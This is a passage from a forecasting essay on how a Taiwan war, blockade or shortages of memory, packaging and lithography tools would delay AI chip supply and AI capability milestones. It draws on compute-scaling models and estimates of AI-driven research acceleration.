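AI companies could take over much of the remaining wafer capacity, but this would be a one-time gain. TSMC's rivals had about a tenth of leading-edge capacity in 2025, or some 335,000 wafers a year. Adding 240,000 from Arizona gives 575,000, which is 78 per cent of the 740,000 that AI needed in 2026. If AI companies got half of the 575,000, they would have 39 per cent of what AI needed that year.

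To get even that much, they would have to displace very wealthy companies. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) shows that Apple already depends on the Arizona site. If those chips are phone processors, with about 500 on each wafer, they take 200,000 wafers a year, which is most of the first fab's planned capacity.

Ted Sanders thought Apple would have won such a contest in 2023. By 2026 the AI companies look stronger. A wafer might yield 50 processors of the H100's size, worth $1.25 million at $25,000 each. The same wafer could supply chips for 500 phones, worth $400,000 at $800 each. These are rough numbers, and the AI chips also need expensive memory and packaging, but Nvidia could probably pay more per wafer than Apple.

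Patel is less optimistic about shifting capacity, saying AI has already taken so much from phones and computers that almost nothing is left to move. This seems inconsistent with AI's 12 per cent share in 2025, but the share has grown since, and Patel was describing a normal market in which TSMC wants to keep its old customers. He expects TSMC to trim Apple's orders rather than refuse them. In a war, prices and government orders could shift much more capacity to AI.

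AI companies might not be able to outbid every other user for the remaining leading-edge wafers. Armed forces, hospitals and telephone networks need chips too, and AI servers also need ordinary processors, which Intel makes in its own fabs. It seems more reasonable to assume that AI gets half to two thirds of these wafers than all of them.

### The loss of TSMC's engineers

The estimate of three to five years assumes that the Arizona fabs keep working without help from Taiwan and that at least some of TSMC's engineers get out of Taiwan. If neither is true, new fabs might take a year or more after completion to reach high output.

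Evacuating TSMC's engineers would still leave a long delay. In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel how much of the risk would go away if someone flew every TSMC process engineer off the island. Dylan Patel answered that they would bring the know-how but would still have to rebuild the capacity in Arizona or elsewhere, which would take a long time. By the figures above, experienced staff might save a year or two on starting up new fabs, but could do little to shorten the years spent building them.

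Yadav and Reason think a large evacuation by sea is unlikely. Someone would have to identify the irreplaceable employees in advance, and those employees would have to agree to leave, which people with families in Taiwan might refuse to do. TSMC's staff already in Arizona are therefore more valuable to a recovery than an equal number in Taiwan who might be rescued.

### Restarting fabs after a blockade

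Taiwan's earthquakes show how fast undamaged fabs can restart when everything around them still works. The September 1999 earthquake cut power to Hsinchu for several days, and chipmakers there needed roughly two weeks to restore most production. After the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC had over 70 per cent of its tools running within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The second recovery was faster largely because the fabs kept their power and TSMC had worked since 1999 to protect its equipment.

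These are lower limits for a blockade, because in 1999 and 2024 nobody had left the island, and chemicals, spare parts and foreign technicians could arrive as usual. A blockade lasting months could exhaust the supplies that keep a fab's air clean and its machines at a steady temperature. Staff would then have to clean and recalibrate thousands of machines and throw away many unfinished wafers. The restart might take weeks if TSMC had warning and enough electricity to shut down carefully, but could take months after a sudden loss of power.

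If the production lines were empty when the fabs restarted, new chips would also take at least four months to reach customers. Finished chips stuck on the island could ship as soon as the blockade ended, and part-finished ones could follow if they had survived storage. These shipments might partly mask the gap, with deliveries surging just after the blockade, then falling, and recovering some months later.

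If a blockade lasted less than half a year, a reasonable estimate is that TSMC would need four to eight months to restore production. After a longer blockade, it would have to replace staff who had left and reorder parts from suppliers that might have closed. Recovery could then take up to 18 months, which is still faster than rebuilding the capacity elsewhere.

### Would the fabs survive an invasion?

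An invader could capture the fab buildings and still get very few chips, because production also requires working tools, skilled staff, electricity, and a steady supply of foreign parts and materials.

#### Demolition and sabotage

Some Americans have proposed destroying the fabs. Fortune (2023) describes a widely read paper in the US Army War College's journal, which suggested that under this threat Beijing would have too much to lose by invading. A reply in the same journal objected that the threat would show allies that the United States was ready to destroy the industry that made them economically important. A Taipei Times article argued against the proposal on the grounds that China wanted Taiwan long before TSMC made advanced chips.

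Yadav and Reason also doubt that the threat would deter China, and they think Taiwan would be reluctant to carry it out. Demolition could damage morale, let Beijing pose as the protector of Taiwan's industry, and give the United States less reason to fight to take the island back. These are good reasons to doubt a planned demolition, but they have less bearing on stray missiles or a deliberate attack by China.

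Yadav and Reason consider sabotage more credible. Chipmaking is so delicate that employees could ruin production without explosives, for example by damaging the masks that carry a chip's pattern. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's EUV machines have a remote self-destruct function and that the United States has reportedly been willing to bomb the fabs if China invades.

Replacement time depends on the kind of sabotage. TSMC's customers keep their designs, so a mask maker could replace destroyed masks in weeks or months. A wrecked EUV machine is much harder to replace. If someone only locked the machines and could unlock them later, the fabs might restart about as fast as after a long blockade, but only if Taiwan's defenders, or somebody they trusted, were back in control.

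#### Running captured fabs

China would need foreign help to run the fabs for long. Yadav and Reason write that advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. ASML's engineers would probably leave, and the Dutch and American governments could stop shipments of parts and software. American rules already keep ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

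Yadav and Reason doubt that broad economic sanctions would last, because they would hurt every country involved. A ban on parts for a few hundred machines would do much less harm, and governments have kept similar controls in place for years. The machines would break down gradually, and the fabs would find it harder and harder to move to newer processes.

Production would suffer least in a conflict without much fighting. Baker Institute (2024) considers a scenario in which Beijing takes over TSMC by coercion, and names the scenario after Škoda, the Czech arms maker that Nazi Germany acquired largely intact. TSMC's staff might then stay, and foreign suppliers might keep working with the company to avoid a global chip shortage. TSMC could continue to supply AI chips, though Beijing would decide who got them.

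After an invasion, a forecaster should assume that in most cases Taiwan's output is lost for years. Each way of disabling the fabs is uncertain, but any one of them would be enough. As an illustration, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the buildings and tools survive the fighting, a 60 per cent chance that nobody sabotages them if they survive, and a 50 per cent chance that the staff and foreign supplies needed to run them are then available. The chance of continued production is 24 per cent. A forecaster would have to be very confident at every step to get a result much above a half.

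### Replacement times by type of disruption

The table shows how long AI chip output would take to return to its pre-conflict level, not to the higher level that further growth would have brought. Times in the first three rows are measured from the end of the disruption, and the others from the loss of the fabs. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence above. The last row covers a war that also stops South Korean production, which Tom's Hardware reports an invasion might do. Samsung could not then help replace the lost chips, and memory would also be scarce.

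| Disruption | Replacement time | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine that lets fuel and materials in | None, or a few weeks | The fabs keep running |
| Blockade of less than six months, fabs intact | 4 to 8 months | Tools need restarting, and new chips take at least four months to reach customers |
| Blockade of a year or more, fabs intact | 8 to 18 months | Staff and suppliers have left, and idle tools need repair |
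| Serious damage to one site, such as Hsinchu | 1 to 3 years | TSMC's other fabs can help, but it has to replace special tools |
| Invasion that leaves the fabs standing but unusable | 2 to 5 years | Recovery depends on wrecked tools, missing staff and foreign parts, or on new fabs elsewhere |
| Destruction of Taiwan's fabs | 3 to 5 years | Arizona, Samsung and Intel must expand, and packaging has to grow from a small base |
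| Destruction of Taiwan's fabs in a war that also stops South Korean production | 5 to 10 years | Few experienced manufacturers remain, and tools and memory are scarce |

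## How many months or years would AI be delayed?

If no new AI chips arrived anywhere for two years, later AI milestones would probably be delayed by one to two years. A one-year halt would delay them by between five months and a year. The delays would be near the low end of these ranges if researchers can make a lot of progress by improving software on the chips they already have, and near the high end if progress depends almost entirely on compute. A milestone that was only months away when the halt began would be delayed much less.

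### From compute to time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

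Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link this trend to compute. They start by assuming that time horizon depends on training compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A):

time horizon = F(A × C)

An algorithm that needs half the compute for the same result is therefore worth as much as twice the chips. But finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also use compute. Writing E for experiment compute, the model assumes:

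yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Because of β, a fixed number of chips produces smaller and smaller percentage gains, so algorithms can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experiment compute keeps growing.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute. If time horizon rises as a power γ of effective compute (A × C), the two equations combine into one:

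growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Compute appears twice in this result because more compute allows both larger training runs and more experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold growth gives twofold growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so doubling training compute without changing the algorithms lengthens the time horizon by 37 per cent. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, if research compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, which is close to the historical rate. If research compute only doubles each year, the time horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

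A delay in research compute therefore leads to an equal delay in AI ability. If a war over Taiwan set the whole path of research compute back two years, time horizon would eventually be two years late too. Forecasters can estimate this delay with the same formula that converts a compute shortfall into years of lost growth, as long as they apply it to research compute and not to the world's whole stock.

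### How well does the model fit?

Testing the model requires AI systems that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues used two families of AI systems, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the model is right, a graph of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

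A single slope roughly fit the data, explaining 91 per cent of the variation within model families and benchmarks across 30 data points that spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 per cent.

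This is decent evidence for the link between training compute and ability, but it comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. It also doesn't test the second equation, which describes how experiments improve algorithms. That equation matters more in a chip shortage, when developers would have to rely on better algorithms.

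Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks, whereas outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed the easier range before 2026, so the historical trend may overstate how much each further increase in compute will improve ability.

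### Slower spending alone could cost years

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute through 2030. They assumed that after 2030, compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

AI would then complete month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date expected if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. This scenario includes no war or interruption to chip deliveries.

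The delays are long because the slowdown affects every later doubling. Suppose time horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone that needs six doublings comes only six months late, because most of them happen before the slowdown, while one that needs twelve comes four years late. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is shorter than its 50 per cent one, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length and is delayed more.

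Whitfill and colleagues treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing. When they allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay before AI could do week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability rose from two years to seven.

In this model, then, slower growth after a war could cost more time than the halt itself.

### Progress without new chips

The main possibility the model excludes is AI speeding up its own research without more chips. If AI could do the work of thousands of extra researchers, and that work could replace experiments, software might improve faster and faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules this out because experiment compute is its only input to better algorithms.

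Including human researchers in the model hardly changes the results. If their number also matters and keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. AI researchers could change the results more, because their number and speed can rise much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

AI capabilities seem to have started improving faster than growth in compute alone can explain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, research compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year to explain this by itself. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's AI compute has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year.

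The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so month-long tasks are about 2.6 doublings away. At the current rate, AI would manage them in about September 2027, about six years before the 2033 date. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but measurement error is unlikely to account for the six years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

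#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

The best evidence about the cause comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company progressed about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

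Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, because some progress comes from larger training runs. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers' work, so researchers must speed up even more, by roughly tenfold in Cotra's estimate. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

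Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. After accounting for that extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. If this is right, a halt in chip deliveries would remove a good part of the recent acceleration.

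OpenAI's models show a similar jump. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 of the company's models predict unseen code after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Since early 2026, the models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Chip supply did not accelerate nearly as much, so OpenAI must have found better methods, put a larger share of its compute into pretraining, or both.

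#### What a halt would cost

Cotra's reasoning also gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue after a chip halt. If doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then algorithms must originally have supplied between half and two thirds of it. If the old pace is 1, larger training runs supplied the remaining third to half. They still supply the same amount at today's pace of 2, and software supplies the other 1.5 to 1.7.

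A halt would stop training runs from growing and would also slow software progress. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If research compute stays flat instead of growing fourfold a year, after one year it is at a quarter of its expected level and software progress is at 54 per cent of its expected speed. After two years, research compute is at a sixteenth of its expected level and software progress is at 29 per cent of its expected speed. Averaged over the two years, software progresses at about 57 per cent of its expected speed. Developers would therefore make about as much total progress during a two-year halt as they had expected to make in 11 months.

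The table compares this with results from Whitfill and colleagues' model. The first row uses their simplified equation, in which ability stops improving as soon as research compute stops growing. The second uses their full equation, in which algorithms keep improving on existing chips, but more and more slowly. It assumes that doubling experiment compute doubles the rate of discovery. All three rows assume that research compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year.

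| Method | One-year halt | Two-year halt | Four-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability depends on compute alone | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Algorithms keep improving on existing chips | 8 months | 18 months | 40 months |
| AI does much of the research | 5 months | 13 months | 34 months |

These delays are measured at the end of the halt. Moving chips from customers to research could shorten each one by up to about six months, but only while the chips stay there. In the second row, the delay would later rise gradually back towards the full length of the halt. This is because researchers would have used up the easier ideas during the halt, and the lead they gained from those ideas would fade as experiment compute grew again.

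The third row may be too optimistic, because it assumes that AI labour grows as fast as it would have without a halt. A chip shortage would limit how many AI researchers a company could run, and slower progress would make them less capable. On the other hand, the row doesn't account for slower progress leaving more of the easy ideas for later.

Under the formula, enough labour can also make up for any shortage of compute. After one year, a developer would need 3.1 times its planned labour to keep software progressing at the expected speed, and after two years it would need almost ten times. This substitution has to fail at some point, because researchers need compute to test which ideas work.

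*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats this problem in more detail by separating coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Faster coding helps less once a developer runs short of compute for experiments, whereas better taste lets the developer learn more from each experiment. In the model's fastest simulations, improvements in taste are enough on their own to keep AI progress accelerating, so a chip halt would do little to stop it. In other simulations, the acceleration dies out and developers need more compute to reach superintelligence. A halt at that point could delay superintelligence by roughly the length of the halt.

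### What deliberate slowdowns suggest

No one seems to have published a run of the AI Futures Project's model that simulates a blockade, but the group has used the model to estimate the effects of several deliberate slowdowns. One of these is a real decision by Anthropic, which Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

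When Anthropic postpones a model, dangerous capabilities are delayed by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is short because Anthropic's staff and chips continue other research in the meantime, and the postponed model can include the results.

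A chip halt would do more harm than Anthropic's six-week postponement, which affected only one use of its compute. A halt would deprive Anthropic of growth in compute for every use. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts that a developer that pauses larger training runs will make up some, but not all, of the lost time when it resumes. Anthropic should make up nearly all of its six weeks, because its underlying research never stops. After a long halt in chip supply, developers would probably make up much less.

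Waiting periods delay AI more than a postponed training run does. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in their own research. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) get a similar answer from the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that research would continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

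The closest comparison to a chip shortage is a proposal to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting this to 15 per cent of each company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company in the paper's example had been using 64 per cent, so the limit cuts its research compute to a little under a quarter of the previous level. If compute grows fourfold a year, that cut equals 12 to 13 months of growth.

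Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough, so the close match may be partly luck. But although the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect most progress to come from software, the estimated delay from a large loss of research compute is almost as long as the time the compute would take to regrow. That favours the upper rows of the table for a long halt.

A halt in chip deliveries would also take a year to create the compute shortfall that the proposed limit would create immediately. If the halt began in January 2027, developers would still have most of their expected compute in the spring, and they could cover the early shortfall with chips that had been serving customers. AI that was due that summer might be a few weeks late.

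### Would a war economy fund AI or starve it?

A war over Taiwan would affect AI spending as well as chip supply. Bloomberg Economics expects such a war to cut world output by 9.6 per cent. If spending on compute fell by the same percentage, and compute would otherwise have tripled each year, the loss would equal about five weeks of growth. But investment usually falls much more than output in a recession. If spending on compute halved, the loss would be nearly eight months.

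These losses would partly overlap with the loss from the halt. While almost no chips are for sale, a company that can't afford new chips is no worse off than one that can't find any. But developers would be hurt during the halt if they lost the money to pay for the power, staff and rented data centres they already use. Higher prices for scarce compute would offset some of that loss.

Lower investment would add more to the delay once chips were available again. If a weak economy meant that compute doubled each year instead of tripling for the first three years of the recovery, it would grow 8-fold instead of 27-fold, adding about 13 months to the delay. Toolmakers and chipmakers also have to invest years ahead, so a deep recession during the halt could slow the recovery even if AI companies later had plenty of money.

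Wartime spending on AI could shorten the delay. Some readers of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast expected an invasion to start a race to build AI. An American government that saw AI as decisive could pool several companies' chips, guarantee orders for new fabs, fund more research staff, and pay developers to stop serving customers. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labour would initially speed up software progress by 46 per cent.

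But public money couldn't buy new chips during the halt, so a government could do little more than redistribute existing compute. A race would therefore speed up AI most if it began when developers had plenty of chips, but chips would be scarce after losing Taiwan.

For a halt of a year or two, it seems reasonable to assume that falling private investment and rising public spending roughly cancel out. For a longer recovery, the risk of low investment looks more important, because governments would have to sustain very large subsidies for years while their economies were weak. A forecaster might then add a few months to a year to the delay. This is a judgement, and someone who expects governments to treat AI as central to the war effort could reasonably add nothing.

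### Adding the risk to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach a milestone at the end of 2030 if there is no war, with about a two in three chance that it arrives within a year of that date. (This is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year.) A 3 per cent yearly risk of war gives an 11 per cent chance of war over the four years. Suppose that every such war delays the milestone by two years. The average arrival date then moves by:

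0.11 × 24 months = 2.6 months

The next table shows what happens to the rest of the forecast.

| | No war | With an 11 per cent chance of a two-year delay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent chance of arrival by | September 2029 | October 2029 | Less than 1 month |
| 50 per cent chance (median) | End of 2030 | February 2031 | Just under 2 months |
| 90 per cent chance | April 2032 | October 2032 | 6 months |
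| 95 per cent chance | August 2032 | April 2033 | 8 months |
| Chance of arrival after 2032 | 2.3 per cent | 7.5 per cent | More than triples |

The median moves little because in 89 per cent of cases nothing changes. For a forecaster who is much less sure of the date, the median would move by nearly three months, about as much as the average. Either shift is small compared with the recent changes in forecasters' views of AI itself. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive during 2027.

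Under that new forecast, the allowance for a Taiwan war shrinks to almost nothing. At the same yearly risk, the chance of war by the end of 2027 is about 3 per cent, and a war would have only a few months to affect the milestone. Even if a war delayed the milestone by a full year, the average date would move by about 11 days.

A higher risk of war makes the correction much larger. Manifold's traders implied a risk of 11 per cent a year, which compounds to 37 per cent over four years. That moves the average later by nearly nine months and the median by about eight.

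The average also doesn't show how long the worst delays might be. If half of wars caused no delay and the other half delayed AI by four years, the average would still move by 2.6 months. But the chance that AI arrives after the end of 2033 would be 4.8 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent if every war caused a two-year delay and 0.1 per cent with no war.

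## How should smaller shortages of memory, packaging and tools be modelled?

Most shortages of a single input would set AI compute back by weeks or a few months, whereas losing Taiwan's fabs might set it back by years. To estimate the effect, a forecaster needs to know which input runs out first, because the industry can finish only as many AI chips as that input allows. Some of the effect is already in the growth rates that forecasters extrapolate, since chip supply has grown about 2.5-fold a year despite several shortages.

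### The scarcest input

The simplest model measures each input by the number of finished AI chips it would be enough for:

output = the smallest of (processors, HBM, packaging, assembly)

Suppose that in a normal month there is enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 100 chips, enough processors for 110, enough packaging for 120 and enough server assembly for 150. Output is then 100 chips. The table shows what happens if one input falls by 30 per cent and the others stay the same.

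| Input that falls by 30 per cent | Enough for, before | Enough for, after | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 100 chips | 70 chips | 30% |
| Packaging | 120 chips | 84 chips | 16% |
| Processors, if AI companies can't outbid others | 110 chips | 77 chips | 23% |
| Processors, if AI companies outbid phone makers | 110 chips | 100 chips or more | None |
| Assembly | 150 chips | 105 chips | None |

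A 30 per cent cut in the supply of an input has no effect only if supply exceeded demand by about 43 per cent or more before the cut (1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43). Processors don't need that much spare supply, because AI companies can take wafers from other industries, which use most of the wafers.

But outbidding works only if the seller accepts the highest bid. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that he would keep prices stable despite unmet demand (Morales, 2026, *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*). If TSMC shared out scarce wafers among its existing customers instead of auctioning them, AI output would fall by between zero and 23 per cent. Outbidding also doesn't raise total AI output when the losing bidder is another AI company.

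The model uses a fixed amount of each input per chip, which isn't quite accurate. If Nvidia put a quarter less memory on each chip, the 70 units of HBM would be enough for 93 chips. Those chips would be worse at running large AI models, but a count in H100-equivalents wouldn't reflect this, because it is based on arithmetic speed and not on memory.

Slack also determines how well the industry can catch up. If packaging stopped for a month, processors and memory would pile up, and TSMC could use its 20 per cent spare capacity to clear the backlog in five months. If HBM production stopped for a month, its makers would have no spare capacity to make up the lost output until new production lines opened.

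The formula for longer halts also converts these losses into delays. Suppose the installed stock is 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. If new supply is 30 per cent lower for the first half of 2027 and then returns to its old path, the stock is nearly seven weeks behind schedule in mid-2027, four weeks behind at the end of 2027, and less than two weeks behind at the end of 2028.

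### High-bandwidth memory

The scarcest input changes as companies expand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited output in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big American designers of AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the limit, partly because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the earlier H200's 141. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using almost all of the world's HBM supply.

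Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. Packaging accounted for 15 per cent and processors for 13.

An accident at SK Hynix would do the most damage. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, from the advisory newsletter techsoda, cites early estimates that give SK Hynix 60 to 70 per cent of the HBM for Nvidia's Rubin chips and Samsung 20 to 30 per cent. If these rough figures are right, losing half of SK Hynix's output would remove about a third of Rubin's memory, and a disaster that stopped both South Korean companies would remove at least 80 per cent.

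Deliveries of finished chips would begin to fall about two months later, because TSMC adds the memory about eight weeks before a chip ships. Stored memory could delay the fall a little. Epoch AI assumes that the raw materials Nvidia and AMD hold for AI chips are mostly HBM.

Recovery would be slow if the accident destroyed production lines, because the other makers have no spare capacity. SK Hynix warns that the memory shortage could last through 2030, and long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

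Manufacturing has become so complex that new capacity takes a long time to start up, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*. This delay, rather than a lack of money, limits production. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, which was 80 per cent of its revenue and twice the minimum it plans to spend on new capacity in the whole year. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and even the EUV machines in them.

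Memory makers also have some reason not to build as fast as they can. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) warns that today's shortage could lead to overcapacity. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half from their mid-year peak because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending.

A longer shortage of HBM would partly spread to other products, because HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to produce it. Howell finds that AI's demand for HBM has already caused shortages across other industries, and Ganglani reports that this demand has made it harder for makers of phones, computers and games consoles to avoid raising prices. AI companies can therefore take memory from other buyers, as they can with processors, but more slowly. Conversion would help little in the first few months after an accident.

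### Advanced packaging

Packaging is easier to expand than memory, so a packaging shortage should end sooner. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. At that rate, TSMC would take about seven months to replace a 30 per cent loss, assuming it could keep expanding at its other sites. Capacity could still be below the level it would have reached without the loss.

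The four American designers' share of CoWoS capacity had fallen to 80–85 per cent by the end of 2025. If their share is still about 82 per cent, losing 30 per cent of total capacity would reduce the amount available to them by only 15 per cent, provided they could outbid every other customer for the rest. But some of those other customers probably make AI chips too, so world output of AI chips would fall by more than 15 per cent.

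A fire or earthquake at a packaging plant would affect nearly all American AI chips, including those with processors made in Arizona. Deliveries would fall after about two months if the damage stopped new work but spared chips already in process, and sooner if it destroyed those chips too.

### Lithography machines

A halt in deliveries of new EUV machines would barely reduce chip output at first, because fabs would keep using the machines they already have, as long as ASML kept sending engineers and spare parts. Growth would slow later, because a new machine usually takes six to twelve months after delivery to reach full output.

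In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) describe ASML as a chokepoint, a single supplier of something essential that has no substitute. They also cite the specialty chemicals that Japan supplies to chipmakers as an essential input. ASML could lose production to a factory fire or the failure of one of its suppliers.

ASML can't meet demand even without an accident. It had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that this will not be enough. Customers are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030, according to *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (Radar Digital, 2026).

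TSMC blames the shortage of tools for its own lack of capacity. In December, Wei joked to an audience of customers and toolmakers' chief executives that TSMC had no extra wafers and that everyone now knew whose fault it was (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*). Wang reported from TSMC's annual meeting in June that the toolmakers in turn blame a shortage of components.

Suppose ASML delivered no EUV machines in 2027. Dylan Patel's figures imply that chipmakers will have about 345 at the end of 2026. If ASML's planned 30 per cent increase applies to EUV machines, it would otherwise deliver about 91 more in 2027. Chipmakers would therefore end 2027 with about a fifth fewer machines than expected. If AI's share of wafers stayed the same, output stayed proportional to the number of machines, and compute was otherwise growing 2.5-fold a year, compute would eventually fall about three months behind.

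AI companies could avoid much of that delay by taking a larger share of wafers, and better chip designs would keep arriving. This is a good reason to model lithography as a limit on growth over several years rather than as a source of sudden shocks. As AI's share of wafers grows, however, AI companies will have less room to increase it further. Epoch AI expects leading-edge capacity to become a tighter bottleneck as chips such as Rubin move to 3-nanometre processes, which phone makers also want. Memory makers need EUV machines too, so a long halt would make it harder to end the HBM shortage.

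### A test case: the war in Iran

Fabs also need electricity and industrial gases. Supplies of both were disrupted after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026 and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (10 April 2026) considered what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months, and concluded that AI chip production would probably continue.

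#### Electricity and helium

The closure raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70 per cent, which threatened to raise electricity prices in Taiwan and South Korea. But TSMC spent only about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, roughly 3 per cent of its revenue, while its operating margin was over 50 per cent. Electricity would have to become about 18 times as expensive to wipe out that profit, even if TSMC passed none of the cost on to customers.

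Nvidia could also absorb much of the cost. In the study's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If electricity makes up 3 per cent of that payment, doubling its price adds $300 to the cost of the chip.

A government short of power could ration it regardless of how much fabs were willing to pay. Like Oxford Economics, the author expected the authorities to protect fabs first. Taiwan's government said that a major gas-producing country had promised to meet Taiwan's needs, and the author thought the United States might intervene if chip production was at risk.

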